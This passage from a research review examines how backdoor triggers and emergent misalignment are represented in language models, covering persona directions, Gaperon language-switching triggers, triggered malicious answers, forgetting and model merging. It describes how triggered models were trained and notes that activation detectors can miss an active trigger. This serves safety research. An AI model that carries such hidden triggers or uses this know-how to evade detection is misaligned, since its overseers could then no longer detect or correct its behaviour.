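| Original model, persona subspace added at increasing strengths | 0.0% to 45.4% |

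The random subspace had as many dimensions as the persona subspace, but it probably carried much less of the model's normal activity. Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The removal may therefore have prevented the model from representing any bad adviser, rather than confining the bad advice to its subject.

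Removing the subspace after fine-tuning, while the model was writing its answers, reduced misalignment by only 36%. Either the trained model can misbehave through other mechanisms, or this kind of removal is too weak. If removing the same subspace from a triggered model also reduced its misbehavior by about a third, that would support the hypothesis that triggered and general misalignment use the same features, even though most of the misbehavior remained.

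Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, also tested general misalignment, mostly in Qwen2.5-32B. Adding a persona direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. This small effect shows that the direction has some meaning outside the model it came from. In a model already trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction reduced misalignment from about 21% to 10%.

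The result depends on how a direction is removed. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7B model away from the persona direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. They attribute this to training compensating for the push by relying on the persona even more. Nadaf's method instead deletes the activity along the chosen directions, so training has no push to compensate for.

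The two studies disagree about whether there is a single persona. Nadaf found that training on bad medical, financial and sports advice moved the activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found similarities of only 0.03 to 0.27 between the personas from different datasets, while repeated training on the same code data gave 0.75 to 0.84. Part of the difference comes from how they measured similarity. Drake and Eberstadt rescaled the activations so that directions that generally vary a lot would not dominate, which reduced the similarity between the financial and sports personas from 0.57 to 0.04.

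They also found that removing the persona direction for insecure code did not reduce misalignment from medical advice. A fair test of the two hypotheses should therefore use the same bad examples to train the triggered model and the generally misaligned model. Otherwise, a difference in features could come from the data rather than the trigger.

### How a harmless trigger works inside a model

The most detailed studies of triggers concern the three-word language triggers in the Gaperon models. Lasnier and colleagues examined their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They ran a model on a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the target language became. To find the heads that normally handle language, they made the same kind of replacement between English text and text in the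 target language, without any trigger. They then compared the ten most important heads from each test, using the Jaccard index,

J = (heads in both sets) / (heads in either set).

If the two sets of ten heads share X heads, their Jaccard index is J = X/(20 − X). The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, so the sets shared between three and six heads. Random sets would give less than 0.01. In the 8B model, the sets shared five heads for French and six for German. The trigger therefore seems to use some of the same heads that the model ordinarily uses for language.

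*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8B model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger into the position of its last token. The signal stays there through the middle layers, and the last layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, accounts for about 63% of the switch to French. The team also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish French from English using the model's activations. The probes identified natural French at every layer, but after the trigger they classified the activations as English through roughly layers 17 to 26, even though disrupting the last trigger position in any of these layers stopped the switch.

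This mostly fits with the findings of Lasnier and colleagues, even though it looks like evidence for a separate pathway. The three clearest shared heads for French in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail. The signal could pass through those earlier layers in its own form and then use the normal machinery for writing French, as in the mixed hypothesis. Kulumba and colleagues themselves describe the last layer as treating the trigger's signal and natural French alike.

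The studies differ on how much the late heads matter. Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the switch to the last feed-forward network and one earlier attention layer, which leaves little for the shared heads. The two teams used different disruptions and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But when Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the 8B model's German got worse and its French hardly changed. For French at least, the shared heads may take part in the switch without being necessary for it.

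Kulumba and colleagues call the trigger's signal orthogonal, or at right angles, to the natural French direction, but they also report that this direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. The failure of the probes therefore doesn't prove that the signal is completely separate from French. They show more firmly that a detector built from ordinary French text can miss an active trigger. A detector built from ordinary misaligned answers could miss a misalignment trigger in the same way.

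The early layers gather the trigger in a way that limits its precision. Four of the five wrong word orders still caused the switch at least 96% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the correct order, and a complete reversal did so 69.8% of the time. Scrambling the individual tokens removed most of the effect. The model apparently recognizes each word but largely ignores their order, so the errors arise before the signal reaches any components that process language.

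Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to separate features that indicate the trigger from features that cause the switch to French. In layer 15 of the 8B model, some features in the attention and feed-forward components identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing them had almost no effect on the output language. Changing features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, had a much larger effect. Removing selected ones reduced the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and adding one to prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time.

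By the final layer, the leading French feature mostly indicated that the model had already chosen French. Removing it and the other selected features at that layer did not stop the switch. A feature that is active whenever the behavior appears may therefore cause the behavior, result from it, or be a detector that has no influence on it.

### Tests on models with a misalignment trigger

Language triggers are harmless, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing mechanisms. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to give malicious answers to 500 prompts containing a trigger and good answers to the same prompts without it. In Qwen2.5-14B, activity along an "evil" persona direction stayed near its normal level without the trigger and rose sharply with it.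 Answers with more activity along this direction were also more malicious. The same direction was active when a model trained on malicious answers without a trigger complied with harmful requests.

The shared hypothesis predicts this result, but Su and colleagues averaged the activations over the model's answers. A model writing malicious text will probably show activity along an "evil" direction regardless of how the trigger caused that text, just as the last-layer feature in Gaperon was active because the model was already writing French. Measuring the direction at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, would avoid this problem. Su and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and they did not remove the direction to see whether the trigger still worked.

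The triggers included both rare words and the phrase "persona: evil". That phrase could increase activation along the "evil" direction even in a model that had never learned it as a trigger, so the test should use a meaningless trigger or also measure the original model's response to the phrase.

Nadaf came closer to a removal test by editing a misaligned model's weights to remove the persona subspace, then giving the model a prompt like those used in inoculation. Misaligned answers again became more probable relative to aligned ones, enough to cross the threshold Nadaf had set for a return of the disposition. However, the edit had not really removed the subspace. When Nadaf extracted the persona again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay in the directions the edit was meant to clear. The prompt may therefore have used the remaining persona rather than bypassing the subspace. The test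 also covered only one strength of intervention.

Dubiński and colleagues connect the two lines of research by inference. They cite the language-trigger results as a possible reason why conditional behaviors are hard to remove, since a developer can't simply delete a trigger's components if the model also uses them for other things. They also cite earlier work in which broad and narrow misalignment corresponded to different directions, and suggest that conditional and general misalignment might be separable too. Experiments show that language triggers reuse language heads and that persona directions affect general misalignment. The results of Su and colleagues make it plausible that a misalignment trigger works by increasing the activation of a persona feature, but this is still an inference.

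The analogy with language also has a weakness. In Gaperon, the trigger and natural text lead to the same simple outcome, a switch to French. A misalignment trigger could produce bad answers through a persona, weaker refusals or memorized phrases, and these might involve different features.

### What changes with model size

Larger Gaperon models use more of the same components for their two triggers. Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the French trigger with those for the German one. Antoun and colleagues looked for individual features that identified both triggers well.

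| Model | Jaccard index, French and German trigger heads | Shared heads out of 10 | Layers with features that identify both triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.18 | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| 8B | 0.33 | 5 | 13 of 27 |
| 24B | 0.43 | 6 | no reliable result |

Both measures suggest that larger models reuse more of the same components between triggers, but they come from the same models and the same pair of triggers. The results for the 8B and 24B models differ by only one attention head. The table also doesn't cover the overlap between triggers and ordinary language, which Lasnier and colleagues found was well above chance at every model size but showed no clear trend with size.

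More sharing doesn't necessarily make triggers less precise. In the 8B and 24B models, the most strongly shared head produced clearly different outputs for French and German, so one component can serve both without mixing them up. A feature that identifies a trigger perfectly in testing may still be imprecise, because Antoun and colleagues tested their features against translation requests and ordinary text, neither of which contained similar but wrong triggers. They didn't measure whether the 8B model's features would respond less to such triggers than the 1B model's.

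Drake and Eberstadt found that general misalignment differed sharply with model size, but only for one kind of data and one training method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on insecure code using low-rank adapters. With a rank-1 adapter, the 32B model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, while the 7B and 14B models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank tested. This fits the persona account. However, fine-tuning all the parameters of the 32B model on the same code produced only about 0.3% misaligned answers and moved the model's activations away from the persona direction. With bad medical advice, the same method made the 7B and 32B models misaligned at about the same rate, 24% and 22%.

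Adapter size had the opposite effect to model size. As the adapter's rank in the 32B model rose from 1 to 64, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, and the model wrote insecure code somewhat more often. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that only a larger adapter has room for a dedicated solution for insecure code, so training a small one uses the existing persona instead. A comparison of model sizes at a fixed rank could therefore partly measure how much each model can learn through its adapter.

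None of these Qwen2.5 models had a trigger, so the results measure how strong the persona is, not how closely a trigger controls it. To test that, researchers could train triggered and untriggered versions of the 7B, 14B and 32B models on the same bad examples, then measure the persona features just before each answer with the right trigger, a similar wrong one and none. If the features rose more in a larger model than in a smaller one with the right trigger, but no more with the wrong one, the larger model would have learned the condition more precisely, even if its misbehavior, once triggered, were broader.

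## How model size affects forgetting in later fine-tuning

If a larger model stores its skills more separately, training it on a new task should do less damage to the old ones. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on an earlier task after training on a later one. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), McCloskey and Cohen named it in 1989, after finding that simple neural networks forgot far more than people do. Most research on forgetting involves no triggers, so it tests how separately a model stores its skills, not how well the model confines a behavior to its condition.

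### Points lost and skill lost

If *a* is the accuracy on the earlier task before the later training and *a*′ the accuracy afterwards, then

absolute forgetting = *a* − *a*′

relative forgetting = (*a* − *a*′) / *a*.

The two measures can rank models differently. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained image models to sort pictures into about 26,000 categories, fine-tuned them to read digits in photographs of house numbers, and then retested them on the original categories.

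| Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 million | 27.17% | 0.85% | 26.3 | 97% |
| 19.6 million | 36.99% | 7.76% | 29.2 | 79% |
| 86.7 million | 47.65% | 30.22% | 17.4 | 37% |

The middle model lost more points of accuracy than the smallest one but a smaller share of its original accuracy, because it started higher. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) use a relative measure for this reason, and say that the absolute measure has led to misleading conclusions.

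Relative forgetting can also mislead if a model can get some answers right by guessing. On a test with four options, guessing gives about 25% accuracy, so a model that falls from 50% to 25% has lost all its measurable skill, even though its relative forgetting is only 50%. A better measure is (*a* − *a*′) / (*a* − *c*), where *a* and *a*′ are the accuracies before and after the later fine-tuning and *c* is the accuracy from guessing.

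### Why tasks might interfere less in a larger model

Consider one layer with a weight matrix W. A training step on the later task changes W by −η e x_Bᵀ, where η is the learning rate, x_B is the layer's input and e is the error in its output. For an input x_A from the earlier task, the layer's output then changes by

−η e (x_B · x_A).

If the two inputs are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the earlier output stays the same. Unrelated directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, so widening a model from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions would halve the typical change to the earlier output. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) derives the same 1/√*d* scaling for interference between stored facts, in a simplified model.

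However, similar tasks have related directions. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that forgetting is worst when tasks are moderately similar. This makes sense because very different tasks overlap little, and very similar ones need much the same outputs.

Ramasesh and colleagues found evidence for the overlap account by training image models to recognize five kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, and then five others, such as ships and dogs. A pretrained model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. The larger models' representations of different classes also overlapped less.

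Without pretraining, larger models showed no clear advantage in either forgetting or overlap. In one 42.5-million-parameter model, average overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.466 with pretraining and 0.907 without it. Pretrained models still forgot less when Ramasesh and colleagues stopped training them early to match the other models' accuracy on the first task, so better performance on that task does not by itself explain the difference. Pretraining apparently leads a larger model to use its extra dimensions to keep classes apart, but the evidence that overlap causes forgetting is only correlational.

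Larger networks have also forgotten less in some experiments without pretraining. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports this for wider networks, and Graldi and colleagues offer an explanation for why the benefit sometimes disappears. In a common setup, each internal feature changes less during training as the network gets wider, and forgetting falls. When they used a setup in which features change by the same amount at any width, wider networks forgot as much as narrower ones. By their account, extra width helps only if it makes the network learn fewer new features. A robot-control experiment in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also found less forgetting in larger models without pretraining, but the smallest model also differed in its type of vision component.

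*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in language models to the output embeddings, the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token. Overlap inside the model may therefore not be the main cause. The output vectors drift during training when their tokens rarely appear in the new data. Changing one optimizer setting for the output embeddings removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight setups, which covered models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

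### Why an early study of language models found the opposite

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found more forgetting in larger models. They trained BLOOMZ models on five writing tasks in a row, including text simplification and headline writing, and tested the models' general abilities after each task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, their relative measure of forgetting rose from 9.5% for the model with 1.1 billion parameters to 18.4% for the one with 7.1 billion.

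But all the models ended close to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing, so the larger models lost more mainly because they started higher. The reading comprehension results are more informative because every model stayed above chance. The last column below corrects for guessing, using the scores before and after all five tasks.

| Parameters | Score before | Score after | Points lost | Share of score lost | Share of skill above chance lost |
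|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 36.77% | 27.28% | 9.5 | 26% | 81% |
| 1.7B | 42.65% | 30.09% | 12.6 | 29% | 71% |
| 3B | 48.29% | 31.38% | 16.9 | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1B | 48.79% | 33.05% | 15.7 | 32% | 66% |

With this correction, the smallest model forgot the largest share of its skill, and the largest model forgot the smallest share. The finding that larger models forget more therefore depends on how forgetting is measured. Even so, the 7.1B model lost about two thirds of its skill, while the largest image models retained nearly all of theirs.

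Luo and colleagues used one learning rate for every model size, while Ramasesh and colleagues tried several and compared the best trade-offs they found between performance on the two tasks. A rate that is too high for a large model would make it forget more than necessary. Luo and colleagues also used only one task order, which they acknowledge may have affected the results.

Earlier training also affects forgetting. LLaMA and Alpaca both have 7 billion parameters, but Alpaca had already learned to follow a wide range of instructions. Luo and colleagues measured forgetting on MMLU at 34.6% for LLaMA and 18.1% for Alpaca, a bigger gap than the one between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

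Ramasesh and colleagues also trained language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best joint performance on the two kinds of text improved with model size. This is weak evidence about forgetting, because larger models predict both kinds of text better anyway.

### Scaling laws and spare capacity

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect of size much more systematically. They fine-tuned five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on 12 kinds of text such as emails, computer code and scientific papers. Their measure of forgetting is the rise in loss on pretraining text, which fits the formula

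rise in loss = A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens available, and p is the share of pretraining text in the fine-tuning mixture. The other letters are constants for each kind of text.

The largest model has 31 times as many parameters as the smallest. For scientific papers, α is 0.74, so this increase in size makes the part of the rise that depends on size about 12.7 times smaller. For general web text, α is only 0.32, and the same increase makes this part about three times smaller. Adding pretraining text also reduces it. For scientific papers, B is 544, so a mixture with 1% pretraining text reduces this part by as much as making the model 6.4 times larger.

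Larger models probably forget less because they have more unused capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this by pretraining small models on English and then teaching them Spanish. A model with 6 million parameters forgot more English when it had been pretrained for longer, which suggests that it had less room left for Spanish. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. They had needed less text to reach that loss, so they had more unused capacity. However, penalizing changes to a model's predictions on its old data reduced forgetting much more than extra size did.

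Ramasesh and colleagues found the opposite effect in image models, which forgot less after longer pretraining. Those models probably had plenty of spare capacity, so more pretraining could improve their representations without using up the capacity needed for later tasks. A small language model trained on an enormous amount of text may have little capacity left, and may therefore forget more than its size alone would suggest.

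### Little benefit of size in newer language models

The advantage of larger models is much less clear above about 3 billion parameters. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions, using many combinations of training settings. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at every size. To do well on the science questions, each model had to become substantially worse at other tasks.

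This doesn't necessarily contradict the scaling law. With 30 million tokens of scientific papers and no pretraining text in the mixture, the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.68 for the smallest model that Bethune and colleagues tested and 0.11 for the largest. For models with 3 and 14 billion parameters, it gives about 0.09 and 0.07, because most of the remaining rise is the constant E, which does not depend on size. These sizes are outside the range of the original experiments, and loss on pretraining text is not the same as benchmark performance. But the benefit of a larger model could well be large at small sizes and too small to notice at larger ones.

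Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (*CapTrack*, 2026) also found no consistent effect of size in seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on legal or medical data and measured relative changes in many abilities. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, but losses in other languages did not vary consistently with size. After legal training, the largest model, a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test and 16.4% lower on multilingual tests. All the models had the same training settings, so choosing better settings for each size might have revealed an advantage for larger models.

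### The effect of the training method

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) restrict how much fine-tuning can change a model, so they might cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two methods in BERT-base, an older model with about 110 million parameters. After training on several tasks in a row, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with adapters. But final accuracy across the tasks was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with adapters, so the adapters had also learned less. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), which compares six methods that train few parameters, LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

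LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning may come from the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) points out that an influential earlier comparison tested each method only at the rate where it learned best. In GPT-2, full fine-tuning at a lower rate learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Marek and colleagues likewise found that LoRA learned less and forgot more in a model with 205 million parameters. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) notes that later full fine-tuning also erases a backdoor's triggered behavior more than later LoRA fine-tuning does.

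Adapters also complicate comparisons between model sizes. When Thede and colleagues raised the adapters' rank, models learned the legal material better but forgot more of other material. At a fixed rank, doubling a model's width halves the adapter's size relative to the matrix it modifies. This tighter restriction could reduce forgetting in larger models even if they store skills the same way smaller models do.

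Reinforcement learning generally causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods in the 3B model on mathematics, science and tool use. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left other abilities nearly unchanged. The researchers attribute this to how little the model's outputs on the new task diverge from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it already produces, so it tends to find solutions close to the original. In the language experiments, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

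The reinforcement algorithm itself doesn't seem essential to limiting forgetting. In a small image experiment, supervised training on the correct answers closest to the original model's caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier studies suggested when the learning rate and batch size are chosen to limit it. In Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3B model's internal circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly. These studies show that a change in training settings can affect forgetting at least as much as the differences in model size tested so far, but they don't show whether the difference between the methods changes with size.

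### Keeping a behavior and confining it

A model can retain an earlier behavior through later training without limiting it to the intended context. Suppose a model shows a conditional behavior on 90% of prompts with the trigger and 10% of prompts without it, and both rates are the same after training on something else. The model has forgotten nothing, but it still shows the behavior without the trigger as often as before.

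In the main experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues, the models had a separate output layer for each task, and the researchers chose which one to use, so a model never had to work out which task it was doing. Larger pretrained models still forgot less in another test with a single output layer and no information about the task. But the correct label for a picture never depended on the context, whereas a model with a conditional behavior has to give different answers to prompts that may differ by only one word.

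The geometric argument is also weakest for such prompts. The typical overlap of 1/√*d* applies to unrelated directions, but a prompt with the right trigger and one with a similar wrong trigger share most of their content, so their representations may overlap heavily at any width. A larger model would then tell them apart better only if it represented the small difference between the triggers more strongly, and tests with unrelated tasks can't show whether it does.

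Forgetting can make a behavior more precise. Further training removed most of the early leakage from Lamerton and Roger's fixed-sentence trigger, and a model that generally forgets less might keep such leakage for longer.

Experiments on deliberate unlearning come somewhat closer to testing selectivity, because they aim to remove some knowledge and keep the rest. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), larger models had memorized more of the material to be removed, but after unlearning they retained about as little of it as smaller models did. They also performed better on the material they were supposed to keep. This could mean that unlearning is more selective in larger models, or only that they were better at the material they kept from the start.

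## What model merging shows about the separation of fine-tuned behaviors

Another way to test whether a model stores two behaviors separately is to train each in its own copy of the model and then combine the copies' weights. If the combined model shows each behavior only on the inputs meant to trigger it, the two don't interfere. In some experiments larger models combined better, which could mean that they store fine-tuned behaviors separately. But a merge can also succeed because the copies learned something in common.

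### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. Merging adds a weighted sum of task vectors to the original weights θ₀:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each τ is the task vector of one fine-tuned copy, or specialist, and each λ sets how much of that vector to add. With *n* specialists and every λ equal to 1/*n*, the result is the plain average of their weights.

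For example, a model might have two weights, both initially 1, and output the weighted sum of two input numbers. Task A has the input (1, 0), and fine-tuning on it changes the weights to (3, 1), so its task vector is (2, 0). Task B has the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1), and its task vector is (0, 3).

| Model | Weights | Task A, input (1, 0) | Task B, input (0, 1) | Task B, input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
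| Original | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Specialist in A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Specialist in B | (1, 4) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Both vectors added | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| A's vector subtracted | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The merged model matches the specialists on the first two inputs, but on (1, 1) it gives 7 instead of 5. A's vector has changed the output on an input that belongs to B, which is interference. Subtracting A's vector has the same side effect. The tasks interfere even though their vectors are at right angles, so the angle alone doesn't show whether two tasks interfere.

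In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) use the term "weight disentanglement" for the condition under which tasks separate cleanly. On an input from task *i*, the merged model must give the same output as the original model with only λᵢτᵢ added to its weights, and on an input from none of the tasks it must behave like the original model. This is a strict form of confinement, but the tasks in their experiments had very different inputs, such as photographs of cars and satellite images, which a model can tell apart far more easily than a trigger and a near miss.

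They measure violations with the disentanglement error. For two tasks, this is the share of the first task's inputs on which the merged model disagrees with that task's specialist, plus the same share for the second task. They found that the region of weights with a low error was larger in larger image models. They suggest that each parameter of a larger model has to change less to fit the training data, which would keep the effects of different task vectors closer to additive.

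The table combines their results for adding eight task vectors with Ilharco and colleagues' results for subtracting one at a time. The control is accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition. The parameter counts are approximate and cover only the part of the model that processes images.

| Image model | Parameters | Target accuracy removed by subtraction | Control accuracy lost | Specialists' accuracy kept after adding eight vectors |
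|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 88 million | 50% | 2.5 points | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 61% | 2.9 points | 80.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 71% | 2.6 points | 88.8% |

The largest model lost the most of the unwanted skill, with about the same side effect as the others. However, half of the improvement in subtraction came between the first two models, which are nearly the same size and differ mainly in how finely they divide up an image. So a better model can separate tasks more cleanly without having more parameters.

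Pretraining matters even more. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 from random weights, the single-task models averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but the merged model got 5.5%, about the same as an untrained one.

### How merging changes with size in language models

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested merging in PaLM-2 models with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters. They trained specialist models in eight kinds of task, including summarization and sentiment analysis, and merged two, four, six or eight at a time. The four merging methods were plain averaging, a scaled sum of task vectors, and two that first discard small or conflicting weight changes. They scored each merged model by dividing its performance by the specialist's.

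Larger models scored higher with few exceptions, but earlier instruction tuning also raised scores considerably. As the number of merged 8B specialists rose from two to eight, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.39 without instruction tuning and only from 0.91 to 0.86 with it. On tasks that no specialist had trained on, merged models usually beat the original model, and merges of more than six large, instruction-tuned specialists also beat a model trained on all the specialists' tasks together.

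Newer studies agree less. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) merged Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that specialized in mathematics, coding, languages other than English, following instructions or safety. Merging tended to work better when the original models were stronger. That fits the earlier trend, but stronger models are usually also larger, so strength rather than size may explain the result.

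Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, cover the widest range, with 10,866 merged models based on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fit the average loss after merging *k* specialists with

loss = L* + B·N^(−β) + A·N^(−γ) / (k + b),

where N is model size and the other letters are constants. With nine specialists, the loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5B to 0.430 at 32B, and they conclude that larger models are easier to merge. But "easier" here means a lower loss and fewer specialists needed to approach the lowest achievable one. Larger models have lower losses anyway, so this doesn't show that they lose less of what their specialists knew.

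In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) do measure performance relative to the specialists, and they find larger losses in larger Qwen2.5 models. They average eight specialists in language classification tasks. The last column below excludes one of these tasks, WNLI, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to.

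| Model | Average loss, all eight tasks | Loss on WNLI | Average loss, other seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 13.7% | 48.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 17.4% | 75.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 19.0% | 85.0% | 9.6% |

Nearly all of the trend comes from WNLI, whose scores are consistent with a test of only 71 questions. The merged 14B model got 12.7% of them right. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%, so losing the skill alone wouldn't explain the score. On the other seven tasks, size made almost no difference. Losses also rose with size between the two Llama models, from 17.3% at 3B to 22.0% at 8B, but fell with size in T5, an older family, from 29.0% to 20.0%.

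A few failed merges can therefore dominate an average. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), 7 of 22 merges were destructive at the default strength and the other 15 were harmless.

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured interference more directly. They scaled all the task vectors to the same length, then predicted the merged model's next-token probabilities by assuming that the effects of two vectors add up. The interaction is the gap between the predicted and actual probabilities, divided by how far merging moved the model from the original. The table shows how many percentage points higher the interaction was between code and safety vectors than between code and mathematics vectors in Qwen2.5.

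| Prompts | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| General instructions | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Safety | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

On code and general instructions, the difference was largest in the largest model, which is hard to explain if extra capacity keeps tasks separate. On safety prompts, it was largest in the smallest model. But these are differences between two pairs of tasks, so total interference could have followed a different pattern.

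The result also depended on the prompt's format. At 1.5B, putting public code prompts into the template used in training reduced the difference from 6.9 points to 0.3, while with an unfamiliar chat template it was 12.5. A test that used the training format could therefore miss the problem, whereas conditional misalignment can be missed when a test departs from that format.

Larger models seem to merge better in several broad comparisons. But the newer studies don't show that merging larger models preserves more of each specialist's skill or causes less interference, and the effect of size is hard to separate from the effects of better pretraining and instruction tuning.

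### Why right angles are weak evidence

Ilharco and colleagues noticed that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, and speculated that this is why adding them causes little interference. But the 1/√*d* rule for unrelated directions applies to weights as well as activations. For a billion weights, it gives a typical cosine of about 0.00003, so even a cosine as small as 0.01 is more than 300 times the random level.

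Several recent papers compare task vectors with such a baseline. *Mostly Reading* (2026) covers 150 adapters, each trained on one document. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models specialized for different tasks, and *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) covers adapters for separately pretrained models.

| Pair of task vectors | Cosine | Random baseline |
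|---|---|---|
| Adapters for different documents | 0.0066 | 0.00002 |
| Reinforcement learning specialists | 0.06–0.10 | below 0.0001 |
| Same specialist at two points in training | 0.78–0.81 | below 0.0001 |
| Adapters for different pretrained models | 0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| Same model and task, different random seeds | 0.424 | 0.0002 |

All of these pairs are more alike than random vectors, but the overlap doesn't necessarily reflect what the tasks have in common. In *Mostly Reading*, the similarity of two documents explained only about 1.5% of the variation in their adapters' overlap. Some of the overlap could come from changes that any fine-tuning makes.

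The baseline, the typical cosine between random vectors, also falls as models grow. It is about eight times smaller at 70 billion weights than at 1 billion, so task vectors could become more orthogonal in larger models without the behaviors becoming more separate. A study of model size would have to compare each model with its own baseline.

Even then, the cosine predicts interference poorly. Across 28 pairs of specialists in a 3B model, Cao and colleagues found no significant correlation between cosine and merging loss. The distance between the specialists' activations on the same inputs predicted the loss much better. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the interaction of a code vector with a random vector of the same length was at most 0.5%, compared with 2.5% for a mathematics vector and 8.5% for a safety vector. Measures based on the weights did not predict which new pairs would interfere.

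Forcing vectors to be orthogonal may not help either. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) reports no tangible benefit from doing so with adapters for image generation. By contrast, *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) suggests that training can produce task vectors that separate better. If so, how well specialists merge could depend as much on their training as on the size of the original model.

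### Shared skill instead of separate compartments

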